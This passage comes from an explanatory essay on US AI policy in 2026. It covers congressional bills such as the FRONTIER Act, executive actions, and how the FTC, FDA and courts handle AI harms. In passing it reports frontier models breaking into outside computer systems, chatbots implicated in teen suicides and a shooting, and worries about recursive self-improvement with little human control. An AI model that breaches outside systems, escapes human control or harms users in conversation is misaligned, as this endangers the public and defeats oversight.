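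Both sides also argue over replacements. Newhouse (2026), in *Agencies backfilled 20,600 employees who left government under the deferred resignation programs*, reports an analysis suggesting that agencies paid thousands of people to leave and then had to fill their jobs. OPM disputed the analysis, saying that agencies had not replaced about 85 percent of those who left. The two figures are compatible, because 20,600 is about 15 percent of the 141,084 people OPM lists as taking the offer, but neither shows whether agencies refilled the right jobs.

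Not everyone who wants more state capacity opposes disruption. In Conversations with Tyler's *Jennifer Pahlka on Reforming Government (Ep. 238)*, Pahlka tells Cowen that the bureaucracy clearly needs disruption, and they discuss whether it could come without the chaos of the Department of Government Efficiency, the team that led many of the cuts. By November 2026 the administration was recruiting again. In *OPM’s federal hiring push runs up against young workers’ waning interest*, Newhouse (2026) describes Kupor, the head of OPM, urging students in Texas to consider federal careers. According to the Partnership for Public Service's *The Federal Workforce One Year into the Trump Administration*, only 7.9 percent of federal employees were under 30 in January 2026, compared with 19.4 percent of the whole labor force in 2025.

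Outsiders may find it harder to track whether the specialists come back. *OPM pulls federal workforce data from website to assess ‘extent’ of information* (Heckman, 2026) reported on December 1 that OPM had closed public access to two of its workforce dashboards while it reviewed the data.

The staff cuts cannot explain why presidents came to dominate AI policy, because Biden was already relying on an executive order and voluntary commitments in 2023, when the federal workforce was larger. But the cuts could make the pattern harder to change. If Congress passes a law on frontier models in 2027, the agencies responsible for carrying it out may first have to rebuild their staff.

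## The view that Congress must write the rules, and whether it can

Rebuilding that staff would take money, which only Congress can appropriate. This is one reason some legal scholars, advocacy groups and AI developers want a statute on frontier models and treat executive orders and voluntary deals as stopgaps. Their critics doubt that Congress can still write one.

### What a statute can do that an order cannot

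A bill normally goes through public hearings, amendments and recorded votes, so voters can find out who supported what. The White House settled the September 2026 accord with six companies without giving voters that chance. In a letter to Senate leaders that month, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) joined Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and others in asking Congress to have the government set binding safety standards (ARI, 2026). They argued that voluntary agreements cover only what the companies accept.

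Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar at the University of Texas who co-wrote the account of the phone calls that halted the May 2026 signing, argues that Congress should govern the development of models and that states should concentrate on how people use them. His reason is that a rule on how companies train models affects people all over the country, so if California writes it, people in Ohio live under a rule they had no vote on.

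A statute can also authorize money. A draft bill by Representatives Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, would have authorized $100 million a year for CAISI and let it pay technical experts more than the usual federal scale allows. CAISI had an appropriation of only $15 million, according to *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), a guide to the bill from Trahan's office. Congress would still have had to appropriate the $100 million separately.

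Penalties are the clearest difference from a voluntary commitment such as the September accord, which sets no fines. The bill that grew out of this draft sets fines of up to $1 million per violation per day, so a company that broke one rule for a year could owe $365 million.

A statute would also make the government's actions easier to defend in court. A group of senators proposed the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (U.S. Congress, 2024), which warned that the government might lack the authority to respond to extreme risks from frontier models. The major questions doctrine makes it riskier to stretch an old law to fill that gap. LawAI, a research institute on law and AI, argues that companies need protection too, because officials now rely on legally doubtful powers that were not designed for frontier AI, and affected companies get no due process.

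Finally, a statute can outlast the president who signs it. Trump ended Biden's reporting duty in a day, but repealing a law would have taken both chambers of Congress. Durability is an advantage only if the law is good, since a badly chosen threshold is just as hard to repeal. A president can still weaken a statute by appointing people who do not want to enforce it.

### Amodei's proposals

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, is the most prominent industry supporter of a statute. In June 2026 Anthropic asked Congress to require independent safety tests of the most powerful models and to let the government block or delay a release that posed a catastrophic risk. Quartz (2026) reported that the rules would cover models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a tenth of the threshold in Biden's order, by developers that had more than $500 million in AI revenue or spent more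 than $1 billion on AI research.

In November, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposing mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators who work inside the companies, and government power to block risky training. He also suggested that a developer wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, so that people have time to find its faults first. He opposes a general pause but has said he would be open to a verifiable one that included China.

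These proposals depend on a statute because a developer that waits 90 days alone gives its rivals a 90-day lead. A law can make all American developers wait, although it does not bind Chinese ones.

The plan was poorly received outside Anthropic, according to Terry's *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (2026). Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports that David Sacks, the Trump adviser, called it "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes the rules for its own benefit. The suspicion is reasonable because large companies can usually afford compliance more easily than small ones, but Anthropic's revenue threshold would exempt most small developers.

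Anthropic's own lobbying is a better reason for caution. In October 2026 Politico published a draft bill that the company had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged the draft much weaker than Trahan and Obernolte's bill and argued that it might make stopping the release of a dangerous model legally harder. Amodei's essay, published a month later, is considerably tougher than the draft. Members of Congress will learn more about what Anthropic wants from the next text it circulates than from the essay.

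### What Congress has passed

Congress has passed AI legislation, though most of it concerns the government itself. The defense bill for 2019 created a commission on AI and national security. In December 2020, Congress passed the National AI Initiative Act as part of another defense bill. The act set up a White House office to coordinate AI research and required NIST to write a framework for managing AI risks. Congress also received a report on shared computing for researchers, according to *'It's got everyone's attention'*, an early account of its efforts on AI.

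That act became law over Trump's veto. He objected to unrelated parts of the defense bill, including the renaming of military bases. The House voted 322 to 87 to override him, and the Senate completed the override on January 1, 2021, by 81 to 13.

Later laws set up AI training for federal buyers and required agencies to list their uses of AI. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 provided about $52 billion for the semiconductor industry. The defense bill of December 2025 required the Pentagon to form a committee on the most advanced future AI systems and restricted some American investment in Chinese technology, including AI.

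The Take It Down Act of 2025 is unusual because it places duties on private companies. Besides setting criminal penalties, it requires online platforms to remove an intimate image within 48 hours of a valid request, and the Federal Trade Commission can act against platforms that fail to comply. The Senate passed it by unanimous consent, so the filibuster was no obstacle. The harm was easy to understand, Melania Trump campaigned for the bill, and the bill did not raise the question of whether federal law should override state AI laws.

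None of these statutes requires a frontier developer to test a model, report an accident or delay a release.

Counts of AI bills make Congress look less productive than it is. Stanford University's AI Index counted 88 in 2022, nine of which became law, and 181 in 2023, one of which did. But bills often pass late in a two-year Congress, and 2023 was the first year of a new one. About 2 percent of all bills become law in a typical recent Congress, so AI bills as a group have not done unusually badly. The counts also miss provisions that leaders add to defense bills, and much of the existing AI law passed that way.

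### The Senate forums and roadmap

Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, tried to prepare a broad AI law in 2023. That June, he called AI a "moment of revolution" and promised "exceedingly ambitious" bipartisan legislation (Jalonick, 2023, *Top Democrat Chuck Schumer calls A.I. a 'moment of revolution'*). In July he predicted a package within months (Bloomberg Government, *AI Threat Unites Bipartisan Senate Group Helmed by Schumer*). He and three colleagues from both parties then held nine forums with company heads, researchers, unions and civil rights groups.

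In May 2024 the Senate AI Working Group published a 31-page roadmap. The group backed at least $32 billion a year for AI research outside defense but left most questions about rules to the Senate's committees, asking them to "consider" or "explore" various ideas. The committees produced no legislative package before that Congress ended in January 2025.

The forums took place largely behind closed doors. Hickok and Rotenberg objected at the time, and in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* (2026) they consider the secrecy a serious mistake. They have a point, because open debate is a large part of the democratic case for a statute. But secrecy probably did not stop the package. Schumer had gathered many people's views without getting the senators to agree on a text, and an election was only six months away when the roadmap appeared.

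### The moratorium and the 99-to-1 vote

The ten-year moratorium on state AI laws failed for a different reason. The House passed it in May 2025 as part of a budget bill of more than a thousand pages. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican who had voted for the bill, later said she had not known the moratorium was in it and would have voted no if she had.

Senate rules let a budget bill avoid the filibuster only if its provisions are mainly about money, so senators had tied the moratorium to broadband funds. Critics ranged from Republican governors to children's safety groups. Amodei called the moratorium "far too blunt an instrument" in a newspaper essay, according to The Hill's *Anthropic CEO*, because it would block state action without offering a national plan.

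Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican leading the effort, negotiated a shorter, five-year moratorium with Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, who wanted to protect her state's law against imitating musicians with AI. The compromise exempted some laws on children and on people's likenesses. Blackburn withdrew her support within about a day, saying it could still shield technology companies from those laws, and proposed removing the moratorium altogether. The Senate agreed by 99 to 1 in the early morning of July 1, 2025. Only Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, voted to keep it.

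The Senate was less united than the tally suggests. Cruz himself voted for removal once it was clear he would lose. Many of the 99 still wanted federal law to override at least some state laws, and later bills proposed this again.

### The White House framework of March 2026

The framework that followed Trump's order against state AI laws asked Congress to preempt state laws that unduly burden AI, but to let states protect children and enforce generally applicable laws. It also advised Congress not to create a new AI regulator and to leave AI uses to the agencies that already oversee them.

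The framework offered little to members mainly worried about frontier models, because it would take some powers over developers away from states without giving any federal regulator matching ones. That trade became harder to defend the following month, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview.

### From the Great American AI Act to the FRONTIER Act

According to LawAI, Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat to support a bill that would preempt state AI laws, and Trahan wrote that Mythos's hacking abilities had persuaded her to join him. They released a discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, in early June 2026. For three years, it would have preempted state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. In exchange, large developers would have had to publish safety plans, report incidents and submit to outside audits.

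The draft borrowed many of these duties from laws in California, New York and Illinois. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, found that the states' more modest bills had become law while the strictest had failed, and suggested that Congress could learn from the states. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported opposition to the draft from industry, labor and civil society.

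The sponsors spent seven weeks revising the draft and introduced it in late July as the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925. They removed the sections on the workforce and research, which *Congress moves at tech pace*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, regards as material for political horse-trading. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets out three tiers of developer, each with all the duties of the tiers above it in this table:

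| Developer | Threshold | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations | Publish a report on each new model; report serious safety incidents |
| Large | Also has revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years | Publish and follow a safety framework; pass an independent audit every year |
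| Very large | Also has revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in such spending | Hire a licensed organization to assess its safety work continuously |

A new under secretary of commerce would license these assessors. If an assessor concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to tell the secretary of commerce, who could suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, with fines of up to $10 million a day for violations. The secretary would have to explain the order in writing and, if the company asked, justify it at a hearing. The company could then challenge the order in court.

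The bill would also limit the executive branch by making this procedure the only way for a federal official to restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. Commerce sent its June 2026 letter to Anthropic without publishing its reasoning or holding a hearing. The government might still argue that an export-control letter rests on different grounds, so the bill would not necessarily prevent another one.

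The bill's computing threshold looks weak. The under secretary could raise it but, according to the summary, could not lower it. If developers learn to build dangerous models with fewer operations, Congress would have to pass another law to cover them.

The assessors would also have a difficult standard to apply. They must decide whether a developer's precautions are good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model brings $10 billion in benefits a year and has a 1 percent yearly chance of causing a disaster that costs $1 trillion. The expected loss is

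0.01 × $1 trillion = $10 billion,

so on a simple comparison the model breaks even. Many people would think a 1 percent chance of such a disaster far too high. The bill leaves that judgment to a private organization that the developer hires and pays, although making such judgments openly is one of the main reasons to want a statute.

The July bill narrowed preemption to new state duties on outside auditing, incident reporting and transparency about catastrophic risk. This won over Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had opposed the June draft, according to Capitol Releases. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, ARI still objected to preemption and to the lack of a channel for whistleblowers. The June draft had protected whistleblowers from retaliation and authorized money for CAISI, but the July summary has neither provision.

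### The SAFE AI Act

Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, published an outline of a rival bill on November 19, 2026. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes safety frameworks, incident reports, outside checks, civil penalties and emergency power to stop dangerous models. The outline is close to the FRONTIER Act on these subjects.

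The two proposals disagree mainly about the states. Jacobs calls the SAFE AI Act "a floor – not a ceiling", so states could add stronger rules. Maloy's support reflects a wish among many Republicans to protect their own states' powers. The sponsors were still collecting comments in November and had not introduced a full text.

### Chip exports and the defense bill

Congress has also tried to limit the president's discretion over AI chips. In October 2025 the Senate voted 77 to 20 for a defense bill that included the GAIN AI Act. The act would have made companies such as Nvidia offer their advanced chips to American buyers before selling them to China. Nvidia and the White House opposed it, and negotiators left it out of the final bill in December. Days later, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its powerful H200 chip to China.

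The Republican-controlled House Foreign Affairs Committee responded in January 2026 by approving a bill that would let Congress block such sales, much as it can try to block arms sales. Some Republicans are willing to oppose Trump on AI when China is involved. But the committee's vote did not change the law, and party leaders can easily remove a provision that the Senate has already passed, as they did with the defense bill.

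### Why the bills have failed

| Attempt | What happened |
|---|---|
| Senate roadmap, 2024 | Committees never produced a broad package |
| Moratorium in the budget bill, 2025 | Senate removed it, 99 to 1 |
| Moratorium in the defense bill, 2025 | Leaders left it out after Republicans divided |
| GAIN AI Act in the defense bill, 2025 | Senate passed it, and negotiators dropped it |
| Eleven AI bills from House committees, summer 2026 | No House vote by September 17, 2026 |
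| FRONTIER Act, 2026 | No House vote by September 17, 2026 |

None of these attempts failed in a cloture vote, though the Senate's 60-vote threshold may have kept some bills off its schedule. But the House has no filibuster, and *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) found that none of the eleven had reached the House floor, a delay that came from House leaders.

Some members of Congress were asking their leaders to move faster. On September 16, 2026, ten representatives from both parties wrote that committees had already approved dozens of bipartisan AI bills, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (2026). The signers included Obernolte and Trahan, as well as Jacobs and Beyer, who published their competing proposal two months later. The House left for its recess despite the letter. In the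 Senate, Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, were pressing for a vote on their own AI bill, according to Solender's *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026).

Committee boundaries add to the delay. The proposals of 2025 and 2026 would assign oversight of frontier models to different departments. One bill would have the Energy Department run tests, some of them classified (Biometric Update, *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*). The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order emergency shutdowns (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026, *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident*). The FRONTIER Act relies on the Commerce Department. A different committee oversees each department, and each chair has a reason to prefer a bill that their own committee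 can control. Obernolte and Trahan reduced their draft to the parts on commerce, which gave it fewer committees to get through, but its supporters were still pushing for a committee vote in late August (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*).

The dispute over preemption explains more of Congress's record on AI than committee boundaries do. It divided Republicans twice in 2025 and is the main difference between the two House proposals of 2026. Obernolte and Trahan argue in Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* that developers need one clear standard, which state attorneys general could help enforce. The groups that wrote to the Senate in September reply that Congress should not replace strong state laws with weaker federal ones. Both sides could accept many of the same duties for developers and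 still block each other's bills.

Industry lobbying makes the dispute harder to settle. OpenAI published a plan for a federal law in June 2026. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that the plan described preemption of state law in far more detail than the tests, thresholds and assessors the new rules would need. If Congress enacted such a plan as written, developers would be free of state rules well before the federal system was working.

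Companies also spend heavily on elections. Leading the Future, a political committee whose backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman, started in 2025 with more than $100 million to oppose strict AI rules. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports stronger rules. Thomas Massie, a departing Republican representative, thinks the money makes a good law impossible. "I don't think Congress will ever bite the hand that feeds it," he wrote, according to Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026). The chip bill's fate fits his view, but several large technology companies wanted the moratorium and lost that vote 99 to 1.

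White House opposition matters most for particular bills. Trump signed the Take It Down Act and has asked Congress to preempt state laws, so he is willing to sign AI legislation. But he has shown little interest in binding rules for frontier developers, and Republican leaders had few reasons to give floor time to a bill he might veto.

### What the midterms change

Once Democrats take over in January 2027, House Republican leaders will no longer be able to keep AI bills off the floor. According to Hickok and Rotenberg, more than half of midterm voters said in exit polls that AI and data centers were at least a major influence on their vote. That gives members a reason to act, but it doesn't clearly show what voters want them to do, because the question also counted people worried about their electricity bills.

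Senate Democrats first argued about who should lead the work. Chris Van Hollen of Maryland, who is challenging Chuck Schumer for majority leader, says the Senate "moves like a glacier" compared with the risks of AI. *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan in Chuck Schumer Senate Majority Leader battle* (Giella, 2026) reported on November 23 that 16 senators supported Schumer, six supported Van Hollen, three others opposed Schumer without choosing a candidate, and about 31 had not taken a clear position.

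John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, asked both candidates for a "day-one plan". In a letter of November 19, he proposed outside evaluation of models, rules on cyber and biological risks, and a select committee on AI, a panel that one chamber creates for a particular subject (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, 2026). He also suggested considering a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves with little human control. Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico had already called for a select committee in September, according to *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI* (Keith, 2026), and the Office of Senator Gallego made a similar request in *Gallego Urges Senate Leadership to Establish Bipartisan Senate Select Committee*.

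Van Hollen prefers a joint committee with members from both chambers. Elissa Slotkin of Michigan wants to model one on the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which Congress created in 1946. Schumer's office answered that he was already working with incoming committee chairs on comprehensive legislation.

The choice matters because it determines whether the new committee could send bills to the floor. The atomic energy committee could do so in both chambers, which made it far more powerful than most joint committees. Hickenlooper wants a panel that would "complement" the existing committees. Without the power to send bills to the floor, it could hold useful hearings and collect expertise, but several other committees would still have to agree on any law. Existing chairs have an obvious reason to prefer a panel without that power.

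Van Hollen also wants to bring back the Office of Technology Assessment, the expert body that Congress closed in 1995 by cutting off its funding. Congress never repealed the law that created the office, so reviving it mostly requires an appropriation.

Trump could still veto a bill that Congress passes. A bill without preemption, such as the SAFE AI Act, should be easier for the new House to pass, but Trump would probably be less likely to sign it. The FRONTIER Act offers him some of the preemption he wants. However, *Congress faces AI test as debate explodes over industry regulation* (Touchberry, 2026) found members of both parties divided over how to regulate AI, and Democrats, who have just won control of the House, may see little reason to give up state laws.

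Democratic leaders could instead put AI rules in the next defense bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than six decades. Trump would have to veto the whole bill to reject the rules. Republicans helped override his veto of the defense bill in January 2021, and they might do so again. Republican senators could still filibuster the bill if they disliked the AI rules enough.

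## The view that existing regulators, courts and states can do the work

Even if every AI bill fails in 2027, existing laws will still apply to developers. With or without AI, a company that cheats its customers can be guilty of fraud, and someone hurt by a badly designed product can sue its maker. Frank Easterbrook, a federal judge, made this argument about the internet in *Cyberspace and the Law of the Horse* (1996). People buy horses, race them and get kicked by them, and ordinary rules on contracts and injuries cover these cases without a special law of horses. Some people who reason this way about AI think a federal statute on frontier models is unnecessary. Others want one but expect regulators, courts and states to cope until Congress passes it.

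### How agencies fit old laws to new problems

In 1899 Congress banned dumping refuse in navigable waters, mainly to keep them clear for ships. In December 1970 Richard Nixon used the same provision to set up a permit program for water pollution. According to a review on Jotwell, a site about legal scholarship, the program never quite took hold, but two years later Congress replaced it with the Clean Water Act.

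Freeman and Spence (2014), in *Old Statutes, New Problems*, argue that Congress now rarely updates statutes as the facts change, so agencies must decide how far the old laws apply. Freeman and Spence find that agencies do this cautiously, considering what the president, Congress and the courts will tolerate, and sometimes claim less power than they could.

One of their two main examples is climate change. Congress last overhauled the Clean Air Act in 1990 without addressing it, but in 2007 the Supreme Court held that the act's definition of an air pollutant covers greenhouse gases. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) then limited emissions from new cars. The agency read the act as then also requiring a permit for any building or factory that emitted more than 100 or 250 tons of greenhouse gases a year. Those thresholds make sense for soot, but carbon dioxide is emitted in far larger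 amounts, and the number of operating permits would have risen from fewer than 15,000 to about 6.1 million. The EPA therefore raised the threshold to at least 75,000 tons. In 2014 the Supreme Court ruled that the agency could not rewrite numbers in a statute, but could still regulate greenhouse gases from plants that needed permits for other pollutants.

Freeman and Spence think agencies are better placed than courts to update old laws, because Congress put them in charge of those laws and they have the expertise. The Jotwell review calls this a theory of the second-best, because its main defense of agencies is that Congress will not act. Freeman and Spence also expected policies that survived in court to last, because businesses would adapt to them. But in February 2026 the EPA repealed the finding on which its greenhouse gas rules rested. Spence's *Naïve Administrative Law* (2022) had warned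 that if the Supreme Court fully embraced the major questions doctrine, regulators would probably be powerless to cut the energy sector's emissions under existing laws.

### The Federal Trade Commission

The FTC's main consumer protection power comes from Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which has banned "unfair or deceptive" business practices since 1938. The tests for unfairness and deception apply regardless of the technology a company uses. A practice is deceptive if it involves a material claim or omission that is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer, according to Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services* (2026). A practice is unfair if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by the practice's benefits.

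The case against Workado, which sold a tool for detecting AI-written text, shows how the deception test works. Workado advertised 98 percent accuracy and said the tool was trained on a wide range of material, including blog posts and Wikipedia. The FTC alleged that the model was trained mainly on academic writing, and cited a test in which the tool was 53 percent accurate on general text. The final order bars the company from making claims it cannot support. The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first violation of Section 5, but it can seek fines if the company then breaks an order.

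Some deception cases involve advertised technology that does not exist. In August 2026 the FTC (2026) finalized settlements worth $930,000 with Cox Media Group and two other firms. They had sold a service that supposedly used AI to choose advertisements based on conversations picked up by people's phones and other devices. The FTC alleged that the service never listened to anyone and that the firms were reselling email lists at a markup.

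The FTC's approach to the AI tools themselves changed with the presidency. Under Biden it acted against Rytr, a writing service that could generate fake customer reviews, and in 2024 Rytr accepted an order to stop offering that feature. Trump's AI Action Plan called for the FTC to review such orders, and the commission set this one aside in December 2025. DiResta (2026), in *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation*, explains that the commission no longer considers a tool illegal merely because someone might use it for fraud. Section 5 was the same in both years, so it gave Rytr little more certainty than an executive order would have.

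The FTC has also used Section 5 against state AI rules. In July 2026 it proposed a policy statement under which a company that secretly steers a model's answers toward ideological goals could be deceiving its users (FTC (2026)). The commission singled out Colorado's law on AI discrimination, which it believes pushes companies to alter what their models produce. The Electronic Privacy Information Center rejected the idea that a company might break federal law by obeying a state one (EPIC (2026)). The proposal may have little practical force because, according to the law firm BCLP's *Ctrl Alt Deceive*, a policy statement is the least binding of the FTC's tools.

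Frontier developers came under direct FTC scrutiny in October 2026, after several disclosed that their models had broken into outside computer systems. *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) reported that the commission had sent Anthropic and OpenAI demands of more than 50 pages each, covering security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. Twelve days later, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives on the day the company began pitching its public share offering to investors (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*). Anthropic had warned those investors that it would probably keep receiving disproportionate government attention. The FTC replied that people at other companies had received demands too, without naming them.

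The investigation will test how far Section 5 reaches. If a company told customers that its models were safely contained when it knew they weren't, the FTC has a fairly ordinary deception case. A company that promised nothing would be harder to pursue, which gives developers a reason to say less about safety. The unfairness test might cover a break-in that exposed people's personal data. But if an unreleased model is only capable of serious harm, no consumer has yet bought it or been injured by it.

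The FTC has come closest to regulating training through its remedies. Its 2021 settlement with Everalbum, a photo app that had used customers' pictures to develop facial recognition without proper consent, required the company to delete the resulting models. The violation was in how Everalbum obtained its data, so the FTC would need a different legal theory to make a company delete a model for being too good at hacking.

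### The Food and Drug Administration

Unlike the FTC, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can keep some AI products off the market until their makers show that they work. Congress gave it this power over medical devices in 1976. Software counts as a device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease, with some exceptions Congress added in 2016.

In April 2018 the FDA authorized IDx-DR, the first AI system allowed to screen for a disease without a specialist interpreting the result. It examines photographs of the retina for damage caused by diabetes and tells a family doctor whether to refer the patient. In the manufacturer's test of 900 patients at ten clinics, it correctly identified 87.4 percent of those with more than mild damage and 89.5 percent of those without it. Manufacturers of most later AI devices have used a faster route, showing that their product is substantially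 equivalent to one already on sale. By mid-2025 the FDA listed more than 1,200 AI devices.

The 1976 law fits software awkwardly, because a manufacturer may want to update a model every few weeks and a significant change can require a new review. The FDA tried vetting software companies instead of each product, but concluded in September 2022 that this approach would need new legislation. That December, Congress let the agency approve a plan for future changes, so that a manufacturer can make them without applying again. Supporters of existing regulators hope AI policy in general will develop this way, with agencies relying largely on old statutes and Congress fixing specific problems with them.

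The FDA's authority over frontier models is limited because it depends on a product's "intended use". A company needs the FDA's permission to sell a chatbot as a tool for detecting cancer, but usually not to sell one for general use, even if millions of people ask it about their symptoms. When a hospital supplier builds a device on top of a frontier model, the FDA reviews the device for its medical purpose. It has no authority to examine whether the underlying model could also help someone attack a power grid, or to supervise the model's training.

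### How courts make rules after harm

People who have already suffered harm can go to court without waiting for a regulator. In a negligence case, the plaintiff must show that the defendant owed a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and so caused the harm. The judge Learned Hand put the idea of reasonable care into a formula in 1947. Failing to take a precaution is negligent if

*B* < *P* × *L*,

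where *B* is the cost of the precaution, *P* is the probability of the accident without it and *L* is the size of the loss. If a $2 million safeguard would prevent a 1 percent chance of a $500 million accident, the expected loss is $5 million, so a developer that skips the safeguard is negligent.

Product liability concerns the product more than the maker's conduct. A plaintiff can win by showing that a product was defectively made, dangerously designed or sold without adequate warnings. For a design claim, many states require evidence that the company could practically have used a safer design. A safer chatbot, for example, might end a conversation about suicide and direct the user to a crisis line.

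Each verdict binds only the parties to the case, but lawyers and insurers for other companies study it, and appeals courts turn some verdicts into precedent. Supporters like lawsuits because judges rule on harms that have happened instead of guessing about the future. Plaintiffs can also compel a company to hand over internal documents, which few regulators have obtained from AI developers.

The political scientist Robert Kagan calls the American reliance on lawsuits "adversarial legalism" in a 2001 book of that name. He traces it to a public that wants protection from harm but distrusts concentrated power. Lawsuits let people with little political influence challenge powerful institutions, but they are also expensive, slow and hard to predict.

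Sean Farhang's *The Litigation State* (2010) adds that Congress often chooses this system deliberately. Legislators who distrust the president do not want to rely on agencies that the president controls, so they let private people enforce a law and encourage them to sue by offering attorneys' fees or extra damages. Democrats writing an AI bill in 2027 will have this motive. California has already used the method in SB 243, its law on companion chatbots, which lets injured users sue without waiting for a regulator (Mills 2026, *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules*).

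### The chatbot cases

Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old from Florida, killed himself in February 2024 after months of conversations with a Character.AI chatbot. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company and Google that October. The defendants argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's words. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway declined to accept that argument at such an early stage, and she treated the app as a product for claims about its design. The case never reached a jury, because the companies agreed in January 2026 to settle with Garcia and several other families. Mills counts five cases in the settlement.

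The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had discussed suicide with ChatGPT, sued OpenAI in August 2025. OpenAI introduced parental controls about a month later, which suggests that a lawsuit can change a product long before any judgment. Other plaintiffs have since tried to extend liability to violence against third parties. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports that a widow alleges ChatGPT helped a gunman plan the Florida State University attack in which he killed her husband, and that OpenAI has invoked the First Amendment.

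On October 14, 2026, a group of state attorneys general sued OpenAI under consumer protection laws, alleging that it misled users, including children, about ChatGPT's safety.

These cases concern one victim or a few, whose families can in principle receive compensation. Liability works much less well for a catastrophe. The legal scholar Steven Shavell showed in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) that the threat of a lawsuit gives too little incentive for care when the harm could exceed what the company can pay. Suppose a developer worth $50 billion has a 1 percent chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster. The expected harm is $10 billion, but the most the company can expect to lose is

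0.01 × $50 billion = $500 million.

A $2 billion precaution that removed the risk would be well worth the money for society but not for the shareholders. Much smaller harms can exhaust a weaker company's assets. Futurism reported that Character.AI, once worth more than $1 billion, announced its bankruptcy in October 2026.

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), law professor Gabriel Weil proposes that courts add punitive damages when a developer causes a small accident that could easily have been a disaster. The company would then pay for the risk it imposed on others before a disaster left it unable to pay. This is a clever solution, but judges would have to estimate the chance of a disaster that has never happened, and courts now generally tie punitive damages to the harm a plaintiff actually suffered.

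### The copyright cases

Copyright law applies more directly to AI training, because developers copy books and articles to train their models. The main question has been whether this copying is fair use, which the law permits without the owner's consent.

In February 2025 Judge Stephanos Bibas ruled that it was not fair use for Ross Intelligence to build a competing search tool using Thomson Reuters' legal summaries. Four months later, two judges in San Francisco reached different conclusions about language models within two days of each other. William Alsup held that Anthropic's training on books was fair use, but that downloading millions of pirated copies to keep in a permanent library was not. Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta because the authors suing it had offered too little evidence of lost sales. But he thought training on books without permission would often be illegal, since the models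 could flood the market with competing works.

Anthropic then agreed to pay $1.5 billion, about $3,000 for each of roughly 480,000 books, and to destroy the pirated files, though not its models. Farhang's theory helps explain the size of the settlement. Congress lets copyright owners claim damages without proving their losses, from $750 to $150,000 per work when the copying is willful, so a jury could have awarded anything from $360 million to $72 billion.

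| Case | Filed | First major outcome | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Thomson Reuters v. Ross* | May 2020 | Training was not fair use | 4 years 9 months |
| *Kadrey v. Meta* | July 2023 | Meta won on weak evidence of harm | Nearly 2 years |
| *Bartz v. Anthropic* | August 2024 | Split ruling, then $1.5 billion settlement | About 13 months |
| *Garcia v. Character Technologies* | October 2024 | Most claims survived, then settlement | 15 months |

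Even the fastest of these cases took longer than it took developers to release several generations of frontier models. Both settlements also ended their cases before an appeals court could set a rule for other companies. A developer would learn from the three copyright rulings that it should buy its books, but could not be sure that training on them is legal everywhere.

### Suits to stop development and to stop a slowdown

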